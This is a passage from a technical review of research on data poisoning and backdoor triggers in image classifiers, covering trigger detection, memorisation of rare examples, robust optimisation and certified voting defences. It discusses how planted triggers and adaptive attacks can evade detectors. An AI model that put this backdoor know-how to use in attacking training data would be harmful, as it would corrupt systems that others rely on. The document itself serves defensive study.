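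*Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) looked for triggers in the data set itself, searching ImageNet for patterns strongly associated with particular labels and using statistical controls to exclude chance associations. Earlier searches mostly probed a trained network for weaknesses, so their results might have reflected that network's quirks. Adding the ImageNet patterns to images moved the models' predictions towards the expected label. The effect was more specific than that of ordinary image damage and appeared in models with different architectures, which suggests that it comes from the data.

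These natural triggers seem to be weaker than planted ones, which usually make the target label the model's top prediction. According to a summary of the work by Mandal and colleagues, natural triggers move the target label up the model's ranking, often into the top few predictions, but do not consistently put it first. Even so, a search for suspicious links between patterns and labels would find many of them in data that no attacker has altered.

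### A proof from control engineering

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a similar claim in another field. It covers controllers that engineers design directly from recordings of a machine's inputs and sensor readings, without first working out equations for the machine. Some of the recordings are in protected storage, and an attacker can change the others.

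The proof constructs two machines with identical recordings, one clean and the other poisoned. The first machine has sensors that read y₁ and y₂, and nobody tampers with its recordings. The second machine is the same, except that its first sensor reads y₁ + αy₂ for some number α, and an attacker subtracts αy₂ from every stored reading of that sensor. For example, with α = 2, if the first machine's sensors read 20 and 3, the second machine's first sensor reads 26, and the attacker changes the record to 20. Any detector that uses only the recordings must classify both sets the same way, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

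Knowing how many sensors the attacker can reach doesn't help, because the construction needs only one. Extra sensors don't help either, unless the engineer knows how their readings should relate to one another. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that detection needs further assumptions, such as that the attacker left a long enough stretch of the recordings unaltered. They also show that the unprotected recordings contribute nothing to a controller that must be safe in the worst case.

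Their own solution relies on trusted data. The controller starts with only the protected recordings, then uses new measurements from the running machine to reconstruct what the unprotected recordings should have contained. This works only if the new measurements are free of attacks and the protected sensors provide enough information about the machine's state.

The theorem applies to linear systems and assumes an attacker who knows everything and can change unprotected readings by any amount. It shows that some attacks are undetectable, but many real ones may still be easy to catch. The reasoning resembles the earlier example of two bell curves that outliers make indistinguishable. The limit on ε kept the two means close together in that example, whereas this attacker has no such limit and the two machines can be very different.

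### What existing defences assume

If detection is impossible without assumptions, every defence that works must be making some. Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by what they assume, and found a way for each assumption to fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in feature space | An adaptive attack can mix them together |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small change to the image | An attacker can use a larger trigger that still looks harmless, such as a hat |
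| Training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Planted samples with correct labels can improve it |
| Features too common for the attacker to imitate are enough for good accuracy | Many features that matter for accuracy are rare |

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all make the first assumption. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin et al., 2023) relies on the third, and looks for groups of samples that don't help a model learn the rest of the data. Its defence reduced the success rate of attacks to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. Defences that train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote rely on the last assumption. They have proven guarantees, but these ensure good accuracy only against small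 numbers of planted samples.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square" or "shows cat ears". A feature's support is the set of training images that have the property. If an attacker adds red squares to 500 training images and no others contain one, those 500 images are the support of "contains a red square".

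A feature is strong if each additional example of it changes the model a lot. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with the feature when the training data contains exactly k other images with it. Performance here means the margin by which the model prefers the image's label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature at k is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature and grass is a weak one, because one more picture of the breed can noticeably improve a model's performance on it, while one more picture with grass changes little.

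The researchers measured the strength of a trigger on CIFAR-10. They planted a red square in a random 1% of the training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. A typical half contained about 250 of the 500 planted images, but the number varied by chance. They grouped the models by this number and compared their performance on individual images. As the number increased, the margin in favour of the attacker's label rose steadily for images with the red square and stayed flat for clean images.

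This measurement relied on knowing which images had the square. To find an unknown trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, a technique from earlier work that predicts how a network will perform on one image from the list of images it trained on. Each training image gets a weight, which is positive if including it tends to help. They estimate these weights from the 100,000 models. The strength of a feature with support G is then approximately the average, over all images in G, of

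(mean weight of the images in G) − (mean weight of all other images)

A strong feature thus corresponds to a group of images where training on some helps the model classify the others much more than training on images outside the group does. If the trigger is the strongest feature of its size and the datamodels are accurate enough, the planted images are exactly the group for which this difference is largest.

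Finding that group is NP-hard, and the defender doesn't know its size. The practical version runs 1,000 searches for each of several sizes. Each search starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the total. Images that appear often in the final groups get high scores, and the defender deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores.

In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%, a random planted image scored higher than a random clean one between 74% and 96% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues then retrained the models and measured how often they correctly classified test images that contained the trigger. They compared their method with the other defences:

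| Defence | Four attacks with changed labels | Four attacks with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| SPECTRE (six of the eight attacks) | 20–45% | 51–81% |
| Jin et al. | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 83–85% | 84–85% |

Their method was the only one that worked against all eight attacks, although the method of Jin et al. gave higher accuracy in six of them. Their method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. SPECTRE, which had removed nearly all the planted images in its own tests, made little difference to most of these attacks. Published detection rates evidently depend heavily on the network and attacks the researchers chose.

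### Is the trigger really the strongest feature?

The main argument for the assumption is that a useful backdoor has to be strong. A model trained without the planted images should not respond to the trigger, and one trained on all of them should, so at some point in between, adding more planted images must have a considerable effect. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if some other feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

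The first part of the argument guarantees that the trigger is strong at some number of planted images, but the method measures strength only at the number that a typical random subset contains. In one of the eight experiments, with 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the data already contained so many planted images that adding more made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero, and even a score computed with knowledge of the planted images ranked a planted image above a clean one only 61% of the time, little better than chance. Khaddaj and colleagues raised this figure to 99% by training on 30% of the data instead of half. They found the cause by looking at the planted images, which a real defender could not do. A defender could try several subset sizes, but each would require another large set of models. Training 100,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 is feasible for a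 well-equipped laboratory, but even a second training run of a large model can be too expensive.

The argument also does not establish that natural features are weaker than backdoors. The ImageNet evidence is mildly encouraging, because the natural patterns Mandal and colleagues found rarely took over a prediction completely. But they did not measure strength, which here means how much the effect grows with each additional training image. An attacker might also accept a less reliable backdoor to keep it weaker than the strongest natural feature. All eight experiments used standard attacks that were not designed to evade this defence, so they do not show how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

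The second part of the argument also changes the purpose of the defence, because a method that looks for the strongest feature finds whatever an attacker could exploit most easily, whether or not anyone planted it. This is useful for security, but it does not separate outliers from inliers, since every data set has a strongest feature. A defender who always deletes the top 10% will delete thousands of images from a clean copy of CIFAR-10, and some of them may well be rare valid examples. The rare dog breed, like the red square, is a strong feature because the model has few examples to learn it from and each one matters.

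## Rare valid examples that look like outliers, from 2019

Cleaning training data can remove rare valid examples that models need. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that if many kinds of example appear only once or twice in the training data, a model has to fit samples that look like noise to reach good accuracy.

### Why accuracy can depend on apparent noise

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different distances and angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, which gives the data a "long tail". The learning algorithm starts without information about how common each subgroup is, and it may not be able to classify a subgroup accurately until it has trained on at least one example from it.

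In a data set of n samples, some subgroups appear exactly once. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, fitting its one example lowers the model's error by about 1/n. If the subgroup is far rarer than that, fitting its example has no real benefit. One example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the algorithm has to fit both kinds of example to get the lower error from the first kind.

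Feldman's main theorem puts a price on refusing to do so. In a simplified form, it states that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subgroup and E is the average over subgroups. A subgroup with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appeared once.

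Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subgroup. Each of these that a model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the model's expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that fits such samples poorly has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

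The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled samples. If a sample resembles nothing else in the data and most labels are right, its given label is still the best guess, and the algorithm should fit it. If it resembles many other samples, the algorithm can infer the correct label from theirs, so fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

The argument depends on a low rate of wrong labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when the rate is high, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical data sets. Feldman's model also assumes that a bad sample affects only its own subgroup, so fitting it does little harm. An attacker can plant samples that act together and do much more.

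### Measuring what rare examples are worth

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They scored each training image by how much more often a model classifies it correctly when trained with it than without it. A high score means that the model memorised the label because it could not predict it from the other images. To avoid the millions of training runs needed to measure each image separately, they trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per data set, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they then compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

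On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, but it probably understates the value of the valid memorised images, because the removed set also included mislabelled ones.

Their evidence from individual images is stronger. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

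Part of this effect comes from how people collected the data. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sources.

Feldman and Zhang also found that the features of memorised images end up close to those of other images with the same label. This is a problem for detectors that look for outliers in a trained network's features, because a mislabelled image may look ordinary there once the network has memorised it.

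Evidence from text also supports the theory. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, estimated memorisation scores for 6,920 sentences from film reviews. Removing the 30% with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. Many of the most memorised sentences mixed praise with criticism. Among the negative sentences, positive phrases made up 23% overall, but 36% of the most memorised tenth.

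Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried suppressing memorisation instead. They gave every training image an extra, random label, which a network can predict only by recognising that image, and penalised the network whenever its features made this prediction possible. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy. It also stopped helping on smaller parts of ImageNet. In a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the network could no longer recognise the classes with few images. But the penalty helped considerably when they added wrong labels to ImageNet.

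These results fit Feldman's account, in which memorisation helps when examples are scarce and mostly correct. The gain on ImageNet is harder to interpret, because the penalty on the last layer moved some memorisation to earlier layers. Penalising every layer suppressed memorisation throughout the network but did not improve accuracy.

### Trusting samples with a low loss

Many methods for training on data with wrong labels treat low-loss samples as correct, which is the opposite of what Feldman's argument implies they should do. *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) describes two well-known examples. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects the low-loss samples in every batch for the other to learn from. DivideMix fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses and uses them to divide the data into clean and noisy sets.

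Unlike the loss-based filter that Koh and colleagues broke, these methods select samples during training. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) explains why this helps: networks learn patterns that many samples share before they memorise individual samples. Suppose a data set with ten classes contains 1,000 similar pictures of cats, of which 600 are labelled "cat" and 400 have random other labels, or about 44 for each of the nine wrong classes. The 600 correct labels all push the network towards "cat", while the wrong labels are split among nine classes, so the network learns "cat" first. For a while, the 400 mislabelled pictures therefore have a high loss.

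*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that this can work well on tissue images in nine classes of similar size. With half the labels wrong at random, ordinary training ended with 52% accuracy and Co-teaching with 83%. With 90% of the labels wrong, neither method exceeded 17% at any point.

The advantage fades as the network starts to memorise the wrong labels. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) tested selection by loss on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. At the best of three thresholds, the F1 score was 0.49 after 10 passes through the data and 0.29 after 60.

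Rare valid examples share few patterns with other samples, so their losses are high at the same time as those of mislabelled samples. A dataset of 10,000 samples might contain 1,000 with wrong labels and 100 rare valid examples, all with similarly high losses. If an engineer who knows the noise rate deletes the 1,000 samples with the highest losses, about 909 of them will be mislabelled and 91 will be rare valid examples. The filter has a high precision of 91%, but it also deletes 91% of the rare valid examples.

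Small classes have the same problem. In *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) point out that networks tend to mistake samples from small classes for samples from large ones, so a high loss no longer indicates a wrong label. Selecting samples by loss can therefore discard most of a small class, as *Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* warns.

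Wei and colleagues instead compare each sample with the average features of its class, and choose a separate cutoff for each class. They tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. With 20% wrong labels, a mislabelled image was further from its class average than a correctly labelled one about 95% of the time in classes with more than 100 images, and 83% of the time in classes with fewer than 20. With 50% wrong labels, these figures fell to 92% and 74%. The method improves on a single loss threshold, but it is still least reliable for the smallest classes, where losing images does the most harm.

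Another option is to track how the network's predictions for a sample change during training. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), the network's confidence in the given label typically rises faster than its confidence in any other class only if the label is correct. Tracking this can prevent difficult samples from being discarded if they share features with the rest of their class. It is less likely to help with the only example of a subgroup, because the network may become confident about that label by memorising it.

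### Giving high-loss samples more weight

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) starts from the opposite assumption, that a high loss may indicate a group the model is neglecting. It aims to make a model work well for every group, even if nobody has recorded which samples belong to which group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. DRO minimises the average loss over the least favourable reweighting of that data:

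min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], where d(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; z) is the loss on sample z, P is the distribution of the training data, and Q is a reweighted version of P. The function d measures how much Q differs from P, and ρ is the largest difference allowed.

A common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss over the fraction α of samples with the highest losses. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group's average loss can be higher than CVaR, so lowering CVaR lowers the limit on every group's average loss.

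Outliers often have high losses too. If outliers make up 2% of the data and have the highest losses, and CVaR trains on the 10% of samples with the highest losses (α = 10%), then a fifth of those samples are outliers.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) observed the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend. On its 5,049 training records, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. After they removed the 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. Some of the removed records may have been difficult but valid, so this doesn't prove that outliers caused the problem. More convincingly, when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

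### Dropping the highest losses first

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), sets aside the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In mathematical terms, it minimises

min over P′ of DRO loss on P′, where P = (1 − ε)P′ + εN′

so it chooses whichever division of the data into supposed inliers P′ and outliers N′ gives the lowest DRO loss. With ε at 2% and α at 10%, the model ignores the 2% of samples with the highest losses and concentrates on roughly the next 10%.

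Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and on CivilComments, where it is to identify toxic comments:

| Data set | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 95.0% | 53.9% |
| CelebA | CVaR | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | CVaR with DORO | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | Ordinary training | 92.0% | 64.6% |
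| CivilComments | CVaR | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| CivilComments | CVaR with DORO | 90.5% | 68.0% |

The gains were smaller for another form of DRO, based on the chi-squared divergence. On CelebA, DORO raised worst-group accuracy from 67.8% to 68.3%, while average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%.

The researchers chose the best model and the values of α and ε using data with group labels, although DRO is supposed to work without them. They tried several ways to choose a model without those labels and found none satisfactory.

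DORO also assumes that outliers have higher losses than rare valid examples. If the rare valid examples have the highest losses, DORO discards the samples that DRO is meant to protect. In CelebA, the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so even a small ε could discard much of it. Among the values of ε tested, worst-group accuracy was highest at 0.5% and fell when ε was much larger.

### Bad training data and future change

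*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) argues that earlier attempts to combine DRO with robustness to outliers often confuse contamination, which alters the data before training, with distribution shift, which alters the data the model is used on afterwards. It proves that when there is no shift, one earlier formulation concentrates on the samples with the highest losses and ignores those with the lowest, which is the opposite of what a defence against outliers should do.

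Their own formulation looks for the worst distribution near the clean data instead of near the contaminated training set. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a class of linear models that includes support vector machines, the worst-case loss is then equal to

average loss on clean data + ρζ‖w‖

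where w is the vector of the model's parameters and ζ limits how quickly the loss can change. The second term doesn't depend on the data. To minimise the first, the algorithm needs certain averages over the clean inputs, which it gets from a robust mean estimator of the kind developed since 2016.

The result is the first efficient algorithm with a proven guarantee against both contamination and shift. If an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the data, its error is at most proportional to √ε. DORO's guarantees apply to the ideal solution of its optimisation problem, and nobody has proved that its algorithm finds that solution.

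This approach does not resolve most of the conflict over rare valid examples. It protects against shifts in the inputs, whereas CVaR protects small groups by giving them more weight. The robust mean estimator may still discard a valid group that makes up less than a fraction ε of the data along with the outliers, and its guarantee allows for the resulting error.

### Helping minority groups and helping attackers

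In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the conflict using both methods that help minority groups and a defence that removes poisoned examples. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Its smallest group is water birds on land. In CelebA, another of their data sets, the smallest group is blond men.

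They studied two methods that look for minority samples without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model, finds the samples that it misclassifies, and repeats them many times when training a second model. GEORGE clusters the samples by a network's features and gives small clusters more weight. The researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning 1% of the training data, then compared each method's normal results with a version in which they stopped it from amplifying any poison:

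| Method and data set | Share of poison amplified | Share of smallest group amplified | Attack success | Attack success without amplified poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| JTT, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Both methods found nearly all of the smallest group, as intended, but they found an even larger share of the poisoned examples. An attack that would otherwise have failed on CelebA succeeded almost every time.

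The researchers also tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes samples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It removed nearly all the poison, along with most of the smallest group. On a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing minority samples. Removing those samples added almost no security, since the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in both cases. Overall accuracy was also about 94% in both cases, so the harm would not have been visible from that figure alone. The drop in accuracy on Waterbirds was smaller, at 3 to 7 percentage points, and varied a lot between runs.

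Combining EPIc with JTT or GEORGE did not solve the problem. When EPIc removed enough samples to stop the attack, too few minority samples remained for JTT or GEORGE to help. When EPIc removed fewer samples, JTT and GEORGE amplified the remaining poison.

### What the proof about losses covers

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a loss threshold cannot pick out minority samples without also picking out poison. Their proof assumes two classes and an attacker who flips the labels of samples from the group that the model classifies most confidently. If the model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% in that group, it gives the flipped label an average of only 5%. As long as it gives the correct label more than 5% on average in every other group, it fits the poison worse than any valid group.

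The proof gets from averages to individual samples by assuming that the model's probabilities for poison and for minority samples are independent and have the same small variance. It guarantees that a minority sample has a lower loss than a poisoned one 90% of the time only if the two average probabilities are about 8.6 standard deviations apart.

Under these conditions, any method that amplifies all samples above some loss will amplify the poison before it reaches the minority group. But because the poison has the highest losses, a method that ignores the samples with the highest losses, as DORO does, could in principle remove the poison and keep the minority samples. The theorem also does not cover attacks with correct labels. EPIc, which filters samples by their gradients, removed poison and minority samples at similar rates, which suggests that the two can be much harder to separate in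 practice than under the theorem's conditions.

### Reducing a sample's weight gradually

Robust losses such as Huber's keep samples with large residuals but limit their influence. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) argues for a more flexible way of selecting low-loss samples, because some discarded samples are valid and some selected ones have wrong labels.

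One family of losses for classifiers shows how gradual weighting works. If p is the probability that the model gives to a sample's label, ordinary training minimises −log p. The alternative is

ℓ(p) = (1 − p^q)/q

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of −log p, so p^q acts as the sample's weight. When q is close to 0, all samples have nearly equal weight. At q = 0.5, a sample with p = 0.81 has a weight of 0.9, and one with p = 0.01 has a weight of 0.1. At q = 1, the weight of the second sample falls to 0.01.

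A loss of this kind avoids a yes-or-no decision if unusual samples keep enough weight to change the model. A rare valid example can then gain weight as the model learns to fit it, although a mislabelled one can too. If the weight is close to zero, the loss has in effect deleted the sample. The sample can then stay deleted, because the model learns little from it, which keeps p and the weight low. Weights based on an estimated probability that the label is correct have the same problem when most of those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In both cases, the formula for the weights contains a cutoff even though the engineer doesn't set one.

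Adaptive methods aim to set the weights using better information than the current loss. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* adjusts training for each sample according to its "wrong events", the times the model's prediction differed from the given label. The paper reports that, throughout training, this record identifies clean samples better than the loss, even after the network has fitted the wrong labels.

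However, a rare valid example that the model keeps misclassifying has the same record of errors as a mislabelled one, so it receives the same weight. In the earlier example with 10,000 samples, a weight of 0.1 would give the 1,000 mislabelled samples the influence of 100 ordinary ones, and the 100 rare valid examples the influence of 10.

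## Defences that do not need to detect outliers, from 2020

Robust losses weight each sample by how well the model fits it, and outliers can distort that fit. From 2020, researchers developed defences that limit how much any sample can change the result, without judging whether it is an outlier. These defences do not need a description of clean data, which contamination could make wrong, but they do assume a limit on the attack, usually on the number of poisoned samples.

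Several of these defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a result. Unlike the earlier bound by Steinhardt and colleagues, these proofs cover individual predictions, and an engineer can apply them to a model that may already be poisoned.

### One vote per part

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts and train a separate model on each:

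1. Assign each sample to a part by a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and divides by k, and the remainder gives the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. To classify a new input, let all k models vote. If two classes tie, a fixed order of the classes decides.

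Under the fixed rule in the first step, an attacker who adds or removes a sample changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If the engineer instead put the first 200 samples in one part, the next 200 in another and so on, inserting a single sample at the start would change every part.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. The attacker does the most damage by turning a cat vote into a dog vote, which shrinks the lead of 100 by two. After 49 poisoned samples, "cat" still leads by 111 to 109. A fiftieth produces a tie at 110. The prediction therefore withstands 50 poisoned samples if ties go to "cat", and 49 if they go to "dog". In general, the number of poisoned samples that a prediction can withstand is at least

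(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

The calculation assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to control a model, so what the sample looks like does not matter. It also applies if the 250 models have already trained on poisoned data. Removing 49 poisoned samples could change at most 49 votes, so "cat" would still win. The engineer then knows that clean data would have led to the same prediction, without knowing which samples were poisoned. The prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

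*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting defences also protect against backdoors. They guarantee that the vote on a picture containing a trigger is the same as it would be if the models had been trained without the poison, and those models would not normally have learned to respond to the trigger.

### What small parts cost

More models raise the ceiling on the guarantee, which is k/2 poisoned samples, but they also leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or removed samples at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

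| Data set | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned samples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
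| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Models can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote stays accurate and the guarantee covers almost 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine of the 50,000 images, and accuracy is 70%, compared with more than 90% for the single networks that Tran and colleagues trained. With 1,000 models, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack.

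The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Because the images can then be trusted, Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all of them, without labels. Each model then needs only a few labelled images to learn the classes. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote is 89.0% accurate, and for at least half of the test images it tolerates 392 changed training labels.

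*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by dropping the assumption that one wrong label controls a model. It calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote to each of the other classes. It then finds the set of switches that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes, which is a version of the knapsack problem. If every model in the cat example needed three changed labels to switch, the attacker would need about 150 instead of 50.

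Models trained on larger parts are harder to switch, so the best number of parts can be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, using ten parts guaranteed robustness to up to 26.5% more label changes for the median test image than using 1,000 parts. This result applies to an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, whose behaviour a formula describes exactly. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training samples. For ordinary networks, the available method bounds how far the parameters can move during training, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds become useless within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

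### Finite Aggregation

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) get a better guarantee against general poisoning by training several models on each sample. They split the data into kd parts instead of k, where d is a whole number such as 16, and train kd models on d parts each. Each model still receives 1/k of the data on average. Each sample affects d models, which is the same share of the votes as before.

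The improvement comes from the fact that the attacker can no longer pick out single votes. In the original method, every poisoned sample can go to a part whose model votes for the winner, and so shrink the lead by two. With d = 16, a poisoned sample affects a fixed group of 16 models, and some of them may not vote for the winner to begin with. If ten of the 16 vote for "cat", four for "dog" and two for something else, switching them all to "dog" shrinks the lead by

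10 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 22

instead of 32. The certificate adds up these losses for the groups where the attacker can do the most damage, and checks whether the total exceeds the lead.

With k = 250 and d = 16, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against 20 poisoned samples rose from 34.0% to 37.6%. The largest gain on any of the three data sets was 4.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of the vote hardly changed. The method requires d times as many models, or 4,000 networks in this case.

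Even so, few predictions win by as large a margin as the cat example. With the original method and 250 models, only 13.6% of CIFAR-10 test images were both correctly classified and certified against 50 poisoned samples (0.1% of the training set). Finite Aggregation raised this to 15.8%.

### The lethal dose conjecture

These small numbers may reflect a limit on all defences. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify an input accurately, no defence trained on N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can add and remove samples.

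Intuitively, n samples drawn at random from such a training set will contain about one poisoned sample on average. A set of 50,000 can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned samples if a task needs 500 clean ones, but only about ten if it needs 5,000.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three kinds of task:

- **Naming clusters.** The samples already fall into k perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes about k samples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defence.
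- **Pure memorisation.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can classify an input only if it has encountered that input in training. This takes about m samples, and poisoning about 1/m of the data is enough.
- **Bell curves.** Each class follows a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction, and the learner has to find the centres.

A more general argument supports the conjecture beyond these cases. Two possible distributions of clean data may call for different answers on some input but differ only by a small amount δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A learner then needs at least about 1/δ samples to tell them apart. As with the two bell curves earlier, an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing a fraction δ of the data, so the number of samples and this fraction are again inversely proportional.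 But this does not prove the conjecture for tasks such as recognising photographs, where nobody knows the smallest sufficient n.

The limit applies to each input separately, so rare cases are harder to protect. Suppose a subgroup makes up one in 10,000 samples, and its label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. A training set of 50,000 samples contains about five examples of the subgroup, and an attacker who removes or outnumbers those five controls the model's prediction for it.

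Voting can fail on such a subgroup even without an attacker. Five examples reach at most five of 250 models, and the other 245 outvote those five. The examples stay in the training set, but they can have no more effect on the final prediction than if they had been deleted. The long-tail argument implies that accuracy can depend on such examples.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are already as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor. With parts of n samples each, the number of poisoned samples they tolerate is roughly

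(lead as a share of all votes / 2) × N/n

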